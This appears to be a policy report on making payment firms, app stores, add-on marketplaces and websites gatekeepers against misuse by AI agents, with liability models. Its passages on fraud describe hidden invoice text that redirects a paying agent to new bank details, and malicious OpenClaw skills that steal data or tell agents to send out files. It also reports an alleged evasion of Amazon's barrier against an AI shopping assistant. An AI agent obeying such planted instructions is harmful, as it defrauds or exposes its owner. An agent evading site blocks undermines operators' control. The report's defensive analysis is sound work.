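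Much like the patchy complaints against pharmacies, Choke Point had little effect because other banks were still willing to serve the customer. Cutting off a customer works when every bank does it, but then a lawful business cut off by mistake has no other bank to turn to. Any law that makes payment firms more effective gatekeepers therefore also makes their errors more damaging.

The removal of adult games from online stores in 2025 came closer to a general cut-off. In July, Valve removed some adult games from its online store, Steam, under pressure from payment firms. Later that month itch.io, a much smaller store, hid all its adult content from search. Its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains that a campaign group, Collective Shout, had complained to payment processors about a game that itch.io had already banned in April. The store has more than two million product pages and could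 not rely on creators' labels to identify the content at issue, so it hid all adult content without notice and began a review. Losing PayPal or Stripe would have hurt all its creators, and itch.io said a company of its size had "limited ability" to push back.

It is unclear who made the decision. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denies that it evaluated any game or required any restriction, and adds that its network allows all lawful purchases. Valve says, in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), that processors cited a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Both accounts could be true if processors applied a broadly worded rule more strictly than Mastercard had asked. The "lawful" standard is also hard to apply because some of the removed games may be illegal in some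 countries, as PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* points out.

A developer whose game was removed had a contract with the store. The store could not overrule the payment processor, and the processor pointed to the card network. A legal duty on payment firms should name the crimes it covers and specify which firm must give reasons and hear appeals. Under that duty, protecting a brand should not count as a reason to refuse payments.

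### How an agent proves what it may spend

Banks know how to verify people, but a growing number of payments will come from software. In *‘Know your agent’*, Gordon (2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian of the Chinese firm Ant Digital Technologies, who says a bank now has to find out who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops answer the first question. Visa keeps a registry of agents it has approved. When one of them visits a shop's website, it attaches a cryptographic signature to its request, and the shop or its web provider checks the signature against the registry (VentureBeat, *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*). The request also includes the agent's intended action, payment information, and details that help the shop recognise the customer (Electronic Payments International, *Visa introduces framework*).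 A shop can then admit the repair shop's agent and still block an unknown bot.

An agent's authority to spend needs a further record. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and to what the customer has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol standardises these permissions as two signed "mandates". An Intent Mandate records the customer's instructions, including any price limit. A Cart Mandate records the specific purchase, which either the customer approves or the agent completes within those instructions.

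Suppose the owner of the repair shop signs an Intent Mandate for brake pads costing up to $600 from two named suppliers. A system that enforced the mandate would reject an order for four thousand pads because it would exceed the limit. But if the agent bought $500 worth of pads for the wrong model of car, the payment would go through. The record would help the owner and the supplier work out whose mistake it was.

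Stablecoin payments can work with much less identification. In x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent requests a paid service from a website and the site replies with a price. The agent's software signs a transfer from its digital wallet and repeats the request, and the site delivers the service after checking the payment. The signature proves control of the wallet, but by itself it does not show who owns the wallet or whether a customer set a spending limit. Visa is working with Coinbase to make its own protocol compatible with x402, which might allow a verified agent to pay in stablecoins.

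### What a bank still cannot see

A bank may know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mandates recording the shopper's authorisation could provide that information if banks receive them, but they would not show whether the seller is honest.

The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website after a rival bought it in 2026, and fraudsters set up copies to catch its customers. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* reports that ChatGPT included some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions. If a shopping agent with a valid mandate had bought shoes from one of them, the agent's approved identity, the signed instructions and the price within the limit would all have looked right to the bank.

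These schemes also verify only agents that make payments. The flat scammer's agent talks to victims and collects their money, but the victims pay from their own phones. No bank would ask for the agent's credentials, because the agent would not appear in the transaction. The scammer's bank would have to rely on the warning signs it already looks for.

### Who bears the loss

US law limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorised payment, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if she reports it in time. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that the card issuer usually refunds the customer first. It can then pass the loss through the shop's bank to the shop, unless the shop can prove that the customer authorised the purchase. This is hard to prove if the shop dealt only with an agent, so many shops may block agents. The threat of losing the money already makes the shop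 a kind of gatekeeper, with a reason to turn away even honest customers' agents.

The rules are less clear when a customer authorised an agent and it went beyond its instructions. At the conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that the AI provider should bear the loss. That would give the provider a reason to improve its software, but it was one official's opinion and not a rule. Banks seem to be leaning the other way. In October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers about "rogue agents" and told them to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". Banks may hold customers responsible for such losses if they gave an outside agent access to their accounts.

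Britain has gone further than the United States in making banks pay for scams. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost equally.

The split gives the scammer's bank a reason to watch him. Suppose thirty tenants with accounts at thirty different banks each sent the flat scammer £900. Each tenant's bank would pay £450, but the scammer's bank would pay £13,500, before any deductions. The scammer's bank can also see the pattern most clearly and holds whatever money is left. If only the victims' banks had to pay, his bank would lose little by leaving the account open.

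A high reimbursement rate would show that victims get their money back, not that fraud has become rarer. To measure prevention, researchers would have to compare fraud losses with the losses expected without the rule, and count the honest payments that banks delayed or refused because of it.

The British rules on refunds for fraudulent payments fit agents badly. RUSI gives the example of a small firm whose agent pays routine invoices of less than £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so. The firm could ask its bank to refund an unauthorised payment, but the bank could answer that the firm had authorised the agent to pay invoices. The firm could instead claim as the victim of a scam, but those rules refer to a fraudster who deceives "a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software. Parliament or the regulator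 could remove the obstacle to scam claims by stating that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

### Whether ordinary commercial checks are enough

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that fears about rogue agents overlook existing controls. Agents usually deal with other companies through APIs, which let one program make requests of another. The company that runs the API decides which requests to accept. Desai and Riedl argue that this can restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a human agent, especially when models are also trained to refuse harmful tasks.

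Their argument is convincing about mistakes. One worry they discuss is an agent that orders a thousand pizzas. A pizzeria can cap the size of online orders, take payment first or phone the customer, and it has a strong reason to, because otherwise it would be left with the pizzas. The brake-pad supplier is in the same position.

A fraudulent operator is harder to stop. Ordinary checks still help if he sends an agent shopping with stolen cards. The shop can compare the delivery address with the one the card issuer holds, and it has reason to do so because it may have to return the money. These checks fail in the flat scam, where the rental website receives a properly formed advert, the victim's bank receives a genuine instruction from its own customer, and nobody has exceeded their authority. Commercial checks protect the firms that use them, including dishonest ones. McCoy and colleagues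 found that even sellers of counterfeit software screened their customers for card fraud.

Training models to refuse does not close this gap. *AI Agents and the Law*, an earlier paper by Riedl and Desai, concedes that a malicious user can turn to a model without safety training if he has the hardware and skill to run it. The flat scammer may not need such a model, because his requests look honest. Lawmakers could therefore leave most mistakes to commercial checks and refunds, and reserve gatekeeper duties for fraud.

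### The checklist and what to require

| Question | Banks and card networks | Stablecoin services |
|---|---|---|
| Which operators would a duty stop? | Those who collect money from victims or buyers | The same, where people will pay in stablecoins |
| Who is harmed? | Often another bank's customers | Often strangers |
| What does the firm lose or earn from misuse? | It earns fees, and loses money where it must refund victims | It earns fees and usually refunds nobody |
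| Where can a refused operator go? | To another bank after some delay, or to a borrowed account | To a new wallet within seconds |
| Can the firm recognise misuse? | It can see suspicious patterns, but not false adverts | It can trace transfers, but often not their owners |
| What could it do if it tried? | Delay a payment, freeze an account or expel a merchant | Freeze tokens, if it issues them and has kept that power |
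| Could the police do better? | Not before the money leaves | Not before the money leaves |
| Which lawful customers would suffer? | Unpopular trades, and small firms that cost a lot to check | People with good reasons for privacy |
| Would a penalty matter? | Yes | Yes for large issuers, hardly for services without a fixed base |
| Would it conflict with existing duties? | Secrecy about suspicious activity reports (SARs) limits what a bank can tell a customer | The same, where banking rules apply |

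Payment firms should be gatekeepers against scams and illegal sales, and the scammer's bank should have the strongest duty. It should freeze suspicious deposits while it checks them, and pay a share of the loss when it fails to act. The victim's bank should question an unusual payment to a new recipient before sending it, since a short delay does little harm to an honest customer.

Card networks should have to act on evidence about merchants who commit listed crimes, and to follow those merchants when they change banks. The counterfeit-software case suggests that occasional closures achieve much less. Networks should give merchants reasons and a quick appeal, and publish how many decisions they reverse. A regulator that wants a lawful trade to lose its payment services should have to ask the legislature for a law.

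Banks should offer spending limits and lists of approved recipients for payments by agents, and keep the customer's signed instructions with the payment record. These measures would help most when an agent makes a mistake or is deceived. Stablecoin issuers that can freeze tokens should do so quickly when they receive a well-supported complaint, and exchanges that turn stablecoins into ordinary money should verify their customers as banks do.

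In cases of espionage, sabotage and harassment, payment firms should only have to keep records and, when investigators ask, tell them who paid for a server or an AI model account.

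## App stores, add-on marketplaces and the sites agents visit

Payment companies notice an agent when money moves, but the store that distributes its software and the website where it works encounter it earlier. The store can inspect the software but does not watch people use it. The website's operator sees what a visitor does without necessarily knowing that the visitor is an agent.

### What a store can check before it lists an agent

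Before Apple or Google lists an app, reviewers and software can look for malicious code, such as a hidden program that copies passwords. They can check whether a developer who claims to be a bank is one. They can also reject an app with a forbidden purpose, such as one advertised as a blackmail tool.

Reviewers cannot predict what customers will do with a lawful general-purpose agent. The flat scammer and an honest letting agency would download the same messaging software, and a reviewer would be right to approve it. The agent's behaviour can also change after approval without any update to the app, because the model usually runs outside the app.

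Many agents never pass through a store. Programmers install them from code-sharing sites, and anyone can download an AI browser from its maker's website. Some agents run on their maker's machines. Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September 2026, works from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If a store removed the phone app for such a service, customers could often still use it through a web browser.

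### Harmful AI apps that passed review

Stores also miss apps whose purpose is obvious. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Both companies' rules forbid such apps. The group found them partly by searching for words such as "nudify" and "undress", which the stores could have done themselves.

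Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google suspended several while it investigated. The stores acted fairly quickly once outsiders asked questions, but their response does not show how long the apps had been available, which matters more to the women in the pictures. An analytics firm estimated that the apps had been downloaded more than 700 million times in total, although some were general image tools that many people used for other things. Stores take a share of what apps earn, so they have some reason not to check them too closely.

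These apps generate images and are not agents, but a store would face the same task with an agent sold openly for harassment. Stores can already do most of what a legal duty to search for forbidden purposes and answer complaints by a deadline would require.

### Age-verification laws as a test of conscripting stores

Several US states have tried to make app stores check their customers' ages. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. The laws require a store to verify each account holder's age group, link a child's account to a parent's, and obtain the parent's consent before the child downloads an app. The store must also pass the age group on to the app's developer.

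Texas's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it nine days earlier because it probably violated free speech. He compared it to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. Texas appealed. Court orders and amendments can change the status of each state's law, so a lawmaker who wants to copy one should first check whether it is in force.

California chose a lighter rule, due to start in January 2027. The person who sets up a device for a child states the child's age, and the operating system passes an age bracket to apps. Nobody has to show an identity document, but a false age will usually go unnoticed.

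The Texas case shows the risk of using app stores to identify everyone. Apple objected that people would have to hand over sensitive data even to download a weather app. An identity check for all agent software would be just as broad and achieve less, because the flat scammer's name and age don't reveal his plans. Checks limited to a few dangerous tools would be easier to defend, although software that conveys information might still be partly protected as speech.

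### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

On OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, add-ons such as the repair shop's catalogue reader are called skills. A skill is mainly a set of written instructions, sometimes with code. Users can get skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. At first, anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish one there.

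In February 2026, Koi Security reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 (about 12%) to be malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, with instructions to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, the prerequisite was a program that steals passwords and other data.

Koi sells protection against such attacks, and its figure is a share of listings rather than installations. Few people may have installed the malicious skills. But the concentration of those skills in one campaign is useful evidence, because a marketplace that verified its publishers, or limited how many skills a new account could list, would have made that campaign much harder.

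ClawHub first let users report skills and hid any that more than three people had reported. It then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. It blocks skills flagged as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw's developers cautioned that scanning would not catch everything. A skill with no harmful code may still do harm if it contains a sentence telling the agent to send its owner's files to a stranger.

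In these attacks the operator is a victim. If the repair shop's owner installs a malicious catalogue reader, a thief may get her card details and the key to her model account, and run a scam in her name. The marketplace is the firm in the chain best placed to prevent this, because it can inspect the add-on before she installs it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites often want to keep AI agents out even when no law requires it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, has become the main test of whether US law will help websites do so.

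Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon set up a technical barrier in August 2025, and that its complaint alleges Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier within 24 hours.

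Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It reasoned that customers could let the Assistant use their accounts, but that Amazon had not given it permission. The ban had little practical effect, because the judge delayed it for a week and the appeals court then suspended it. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the judge also refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's possible losses.

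The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

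Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In its view, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason.

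The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that claims based on contract or tort remain open, and that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, might be treated differently. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. The decision does not give agents a right to access websites, which may still block them by technical means.

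Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

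Amazon had also begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so its requests may well reach Amazon from Meta's computers rather than the customer's. If so, the August ruling would protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity.

### Blocking abuse and blocking competitors

Amazon has plausible security reasons for its blocks. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. An agent that holds thousands of passwords would be a valuable target for thieves, and a website that cannot recognise agents cannot easily stop one that goes wrong. Meta says Muse keeps login details in secure storage and never sees them. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

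Amazon also has commercial reasons. It earned $68 billion from advertising in the year before the Muse dispute, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product bypasses the adverts. In May 2026 Amazon put its own AI assistant into its search bar (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition. Amazon answered that it feared a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

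Either motive can lead to the same block, so a court cannot infer the motive from the block alone. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, accepts that websites need the power to repel hostile attacks but expects them to claim more power than they need. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned before the August ruling that a veto over agents could restrict consumer choice and protect advertising revenue.

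Blanket blocks also weaken security over time. If a website turns away every agent that identifies itself, honest developers have a reason to stop identifying theirs, and the website can then no longer tell those agents from a criminal's. Some measures also work only if developers choose to comply. Amazon has listed OpenAI's bots in its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors where they may go, but eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that a bot can ignore the file.

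A better arrangement would reward agents for identifying themselves. Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, advise developers to make agents that disclose what they are, keep logs, respect limits on how often they send requests, and show a website's terms to the human user for approval. A large website that still refused such an agent could be required to give a specific reason, much as *Delegation Rights* proposes. The website could justify its refusal by citing repeated failed logins, but not lost advertising.

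### The checklist and three verdicts

| Question | App stores | Add-on marketplaces | Destination websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which operators would a duty stop? | Those who need an openly harmful app | Few operators; mainly publishers who attack them | Those whose agents behave abnormally on the site |
| Who is harmed? | Users and strangers | Mostly users, then strangers if thieves exploit their accounts | The site, its users, or people deceived by what it hosts |
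| What does the firm lose or earn from misuse? | It risks its reputation but shares in sales | It loses trust; a free marketplace may earn nothing | It bears many losses itself, but may earn fees from false adverts |
| Where can a refused party go? | To a website or code-sharing site | To another marketplace or a new account | To another site, or back in disguise |
| Can the firm recognise misuse? | Bad code and stated purposes, but not later use | Much bad code, fewer harmful instructions | Suspicious behaviour, but not always that a visitor is an agent |
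| What could it do if it tried? | Reject or remove an app | Verify publishers, scan, remove and warn | Limit requests, ask for confirmation or block |
| Could the police do better? | Not before release | Not before installation | Not while the agent is active |
| Which lawful users would suffer? | Small developers, and everyone if all need identity checks | Hobbyists who publish anonymously | Customers who rely on agents, including some disabled people |
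| Would a penalty matter? | Yes for Apple and Google | Less for volunteer projects | Yes for large sites |
| Would it conflict with existing duties? | Privacy and free-speech law | Privacy law, if it must identify publishers | Competition law, if it excludes rivals |

App stores should have a limited duty to screen for malicious code, false identities and openly criminal purposes, and to remove an app quickly when a complaint shows that it has any of these. They should also watch for developers of removed apps returning under another name. Lawmakers should not make them responsible for what customers later do with a lawful agent, or require them to identify everyone who downloads one.

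The case is stronger for add-on marketplaces, because an add-on may gain access to everything its agent can reach. Marketplaces should scan every add-on and update, and verify publishers whose add-ons handle passwords, payments or private files. When they remove a malicious add-on, they should warn the people who installed it, since removing the listing does not delete their copies. A small volunteer marketplace could meet most of this duty with automatic scanning and a working address for complaints.

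Destination websites should have no general duty to exclude agents, because many already have too much reason to do so. They should take reasonable care to protect the accounts they hold, and be free to block agents that hide their identity or behave abusively. A website that publishes material that deceives other people, like the rental website in the flat scam, should have to act on complaints under the rules for platforms, whether a person or an agent posted the material.

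## Choosing the duty, the liability rule and the penalty

After choosing a gatekeeper, a legislature must decide what the firm has to do and what it should pay when misuse gets through. Hamdani argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that making gatekeepers pay for all the harm would lead them to turn away too many honest customers, even though economists usually want whoever can prevent a loss to bear it.

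### Why full liability turns away honest customers

In a hypothetical example, a model API provider earns a margin (m) of $20 a year from each small customer, and the customer gets a benefit (B) of $200 beyond what she pays. A customer who misuses the account causes harm (H) of $100,000. The provider can only estimate the probability (p) that a given customer will do so.

If the provider must pay a penalty F for each misuse, it refuses a customer when the expected penalty exceeds its margin:

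p × F > m

A refusal also costs the customer her benefit, so it is worthwhile for society only when

p × H > m + B

From society's standpoint, a provider should therefore refuse customers whose probability of misuse is above 0.22% (220 ÷ 100,000). A provider that pays for the full harm refuses customers above 0.02% (20 ÷ 100,000). A customer with a 0.1% chance of misuse creates $100 of expected harm and $220 of benefit, so the provider should serve her. But it refuses her because it would earn $20 and expect to pay $100.

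This gap is called incentive divergence. The provider loses $20 when it refuses a lawful customer, but society loses $220. A smaller penalty can correct the provider's decision:

F = H × m ÷ (m + B) = $100,000 × 20 ÷ 220 ≈ $9,100

At that penalty the provider refuses customers above 0.22%, as society would want.

The same problem affects the choice of screening software. Hamdani gives the example of a web host that stores photographs for a flat fee. Each photograph is worth $200 to the customer, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringement causes $1,000 of harm. Program A catches 50% of the infringing photographs. Program B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones.

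| Average per photograph | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the photographs that stay up | $190 | $170 |
| Harm that gets through | $50 | $40 |
| Cost of screening | $20 | $20 |
| Net gain to society | $120 | $110 |
| Cost to a host that pays for all the harm | $70 | $60 |

Program A is better for society, but the host picks B, because it loses no revenue when it removes a lawful photograph.

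### Whether the market would solve the problem

The customer with a 0.1% chance of misuse could offer to pay an extra $80, which would cover the provider's expected penalty and still leave her $120 better off. A competing provider could also attract such customers by promising to refuse fewer of them.

Hamdani accepts that competition helps but sees several obstacles. Customers cannot easily observe how strictly a provider screens. Users of Microsoft's Hotmail, for example, took months to discover that it was blocking some of their outgoing messages as part of a campaign against spam. A provider that promises lenient screening gives opponents evidence to use against it in court and may attract wrongdoers. Many people also get internet access from a university or employer they chose for other reasons. An employee who uses her company's AI agent is in the same position.

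*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about mistaken refusals, using a formal model of a platform that connects users with safe and harmful firms. When the harmful firms cannot pay for all the harm they cause, the best penalty for the platform may be lower than the uncompensated amount, because a higher penalty can make the platform spend too much on catching them. When the model allowed the platform to block safe firms by mistake, the best penalty stayed the same or rose.

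This is probably because the platform in this model charges safe firms as much as they are willing to pay, so it bears the whole loss when it blocks one by mistake. In the earlier example, the platform's margin would be $220 and the customer would get no further benefit, so the right penalty would be the full $100,000. Penalties should therefore be lower where competition leaves customers with most of the benefit, as it probably does for ordinary model access. The only seller of a valuable capability could face a penalty closer to the full harm if it charges customers nearly as much as they are willing to pay.

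### Where a smaller penalty fails

If a free account earns the provider nothing, m is zero and the formula gives a penalty of zero. The provider then has no reason to refuse anyone, but any positive penalty would lead it to refuse everyone who poses any risk. Some free users become paying customers or bring in advertising revenue, so m may not be exactly zero, but a penalty based on such a small number would be little more than a guess.

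Flat subscriptions cause a similar problem with individual requests. A provider that charges by the amount of text loses some revenue whenever it blocks a request, but one that charges $20 a month loses revenue only if blocked requests lead the customer to cancel. Even a small penalty therefore encourages the subscription provider to block too much.

The formula also requires an estimate of the harm. If a fraud causes only $10,000 of harm, the right penalty is about $900, and a provider facing a $9,100 penalty will refuse too many customers. If an agent does $10 million of damage to a hospital, the right penalty is about $909,000, and $9,100 is far too low. A court could instead wait for the harm to occur and charge the provider a fixed share of it, one-eleventh in the example. That is close to the ten per cent Partnoy suggested for auditors and investment banks. But the court would still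 need to know how much lawful customers benefit, and some harms, such as the theft of state secrets, have no market price.

A lower penalty also gives the provider less reason to check its customers. Hamdani calculates that if the web host received a tenth of each photograph's value, a penalty of up to $200 would make it prefer program A to program B. On the same figures, however, the host would do even better by not screening, because it would save the $20 screening cost and pay only $10 more in expected penalties. No penalty would lead this host to choose program A, since a low one leads it to do nothing and a high one leads it to choose program B, the overzealous program.

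### The duties a law could impose

A law can avoid some of these problems by specifying what the firm must do, instead of relying on a penalty to produce the right behaviour.

| Duty | What it requires | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Verify who a customer is | Criminals can use stolen identities, and small customers may not be worth the cost | Dangerous capabilities and bank accounts |
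| Keep records | Store account details and logs for a set time | Thieves may steal the data | Almost every firm in the chain |
| Report | Tell the authorities about suspected misuse | Firms may send too many weak reports, as in Takáts's model | Serious incidents that somebody can act on |
| Act on notice | Investigate a credible complaint and stop the misuse | Help comes too late for the first victim, and some complaints are false | Cloud hosts, app stores and websites |
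| Monitor | Look for specified signs of misuse | It intrudes on privacy, and most alarms are false when culprits are rare | Firms that already hold telling evidence |
| Pay for harm | Compensate victims | Firms may refuse too many customers | Firms that can both prevent the harm and bear the cost |

A regulator can fine a firm for skipping a required check even if no harm follows. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* compares this to the sale of alcohol, where a shop that fails to ask for identification can face a penalty even if the customer turns out to be an adult. Turning away adults who have shown valid identification would not reduce the shop's liability, so it has no reason to refuse them.

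The size of such a fine depends on what the firm saves by skipping the check, which is easier to estimate than the harm from misuse. Suppose a provider saves $10 million by skipping a $10 check on each of a million customers, and a regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make skipping the checks unprofitable.

A duty to act on notice burdens honest customers less, because the firm needs to act only when it has evidence of misuse. But if the firm is liable only for misuse it knows about, it has a reason not to look. Hamdani would therefore combine such a duty with a required level of monitoring. This combination suits a model API provider, which already receives the text of its customers' requests. A cloud host would have to read private files to monitor its customers this way, so the law could instead require it to keep an inbox for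 complaints, read them by a deadline and search its existing traffic records.

The choice between refusing and reporting also depends on how often offenders are caught and how severely they are punished. *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang 2023) considers what happens when a government punishes a crime more severely but catches fewer offenders. A gatekeeper that only has to refuse wrongdoers then has less reason to be careful, because fewer of its failures come to light, and the tougher sentence does not make refusal a stronger deterrent. Reporting does become a stronger deterrent, because a report can lead to the tougher sentence. But the gatekeeper also has less to fear if it fails to report, so the overall effect on reporting is uncertain. Lawmakers who rely on reports therefore need to pay for investigators as well as raise sentences.

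### Strict liability, negligence and a safe harbour

The customer in the earlier example has a 0.1% chance of misuse. If a $10 check would halve that chance, the provider should perform the check and then serve her. The table shows what the provider would do under different rules if it could not change its price.

| Rule | The provider's most profitable choice | What the provider expects to earn | Net gain to society |
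|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Serve her without the check | $20 | $120 |
| Strict liability for the full harm | Refuse her | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability with a $9,100 penalty | Serve her without the check | About $11 | $120 |
| Negligence, or a safe harbour that requires the check | Check, then serve her | $10 | $160 |

Negligence works best here because the provider escapes liability once it has performed the check. A safe harbour with the same condition gives the same result. But the example assumes a court or regulator knows the check is worthwhile. A court needs to know less under strict liability, because it only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out what the provider did, what a better check would have cost, how much misuse that check would have stopped and how many lawful customers it would have affected.

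Under negligence, a court sets the standard after the harm has happened, whereas a safe harbour can list the required measures in advance. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* points out that courts may disagree while a technology is changing quickly, so firms will take too many precautions. A fixed list gives them more certainty but may soon go out of date. Hamdani does not choose between the two, though he suggests that a lower penalty would make firms less overcautious when they cannot predict what a court will require.

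A safe harbour that a regulator reviews at least once a year would be the better choice for AI agents. A list written before the Hugging Face intrusion might have required providers to judge each action separately, without the benefit of judging an agent's whole sequence of actions. Firms should also be able to use a different method if they can show the regulator that it works at least as well.

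Strict liability has an advantage in one situation. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) compares the two rules for platforms that earn money both from their users and from advertising or data. Both rules led the platform to take the right precautions, but they affected the number of users differently.

| Who suffers the harm | Users pay a positive price | The service is free |
|---|---|---|
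| The platform's own users | Both rules attract the same number of users | Strict liability attracts more |
| Bystanders | Negligence attracts more | Both rules attract the same number |

When a service is free, compensating its users for harm works like a rebate. Suppose users of a free shopping agent expect to lose an average of $3 a year to its mistakes. Strict liability gives them the $3 back, so more people will use the agent. A platform that charged for the agent would offset this by raising its price by $3. When the victims are bystanders, the compensation doesn't go to users, so strict liability raises the price of a paid service and some users leave.

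A free agent that damages its own users' property is therefore the best candidate for strict liability, although that is closer to ordinary product liability than to gatekeeping. In the flat scam and in most hacking, the victims are strangers. In those cases, a negligence rule keeps more customers on a paid service than strict liability would, but this is not always desirable, because each extra customer may add to the harm. The result also depends on courts setting the right standard of care, which will be difficult for a new technology.

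US courts have not settled on one liability rule for online marketplaces. In 2021, a California court held Amazon strictly liable for a defective hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the buyer. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), decisions in Minnesota and Washington suggest a move towards negligence.

### What happened in share offerings

US law has imposed almost strict liability on some gatekeepers since 1933. Investors in a company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, can sue the company's auditor and the underwriters that sold the shares if the offering documents are misleading. An auditor or underwriter can avoid liability by proving due diligence, meaning that it investigated with reasonable care.

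Many scholars believe this threat makes gatekeepers careful. Tuch and Seligman (2022), in *Erosion of Investor Protection*, write that it encourages careful due diligence and that the 1933 rules helped restore confidence in US markets after the Great Depression. Strauss (2025), in *IPO Gatekeeper Liability*, examined how often gatekeepers actually pay, using data on 3,805 IPOs from 1997 to 2019 and lawsuits over the IPOs from 2000 onwards.

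| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits over an IPO | 261 |
| Lawsuits that named the auditor | 16 |
| Lawsuits that named an underwriter | About 80% of the total |
| Accounting firms identified as paying towards a settlement | 9 |
| Investment banks identified as paying towards a settlement | 7 |

One explanation is that the threat works so well that gatekeepers rarely do wrong. Only 85 of the companies filed for bankruptcy within three years of the IPO, and only 16 corrected their accounts for reasons related to fraud. But gatekeepers also escaped liability when there were signs of poor work. In more than 300 IPOs, the auditor was engaged at the time in misconduct for which its regulator later sanctioned it, yet only three of these IPOs led to a lawsuit naming the auditor. Chinese rules prevent Chinese companies from sharing many documents, and the underwriters of these companies were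 more likely to be sued than other underwriters but no more likely to pay.

Contracts explain part of this, because companies usually promise to cover their underwriters' losses from such lawsuits. Several courts have refused to enforce these promises, but the parties rarely contest them. Accounting firms have no such protection, but they are known for refusing to settle weak cases for small sums, so a lawyer paid only for winning has little reason to spend years fighting one.

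Strauss (2025) concludes in a later summary that gatekeepers' liability in IPOs is "largely theoretical" and that gatekeepers are kept careful partly by reputation and lawyers' professional norms. A survey and interviews in the earlier draft suggested that lawyers still treat the due-diligence defence as important and advise clients accordingly. The law may therefore affect conduct even though gatekeepers almost never pay.

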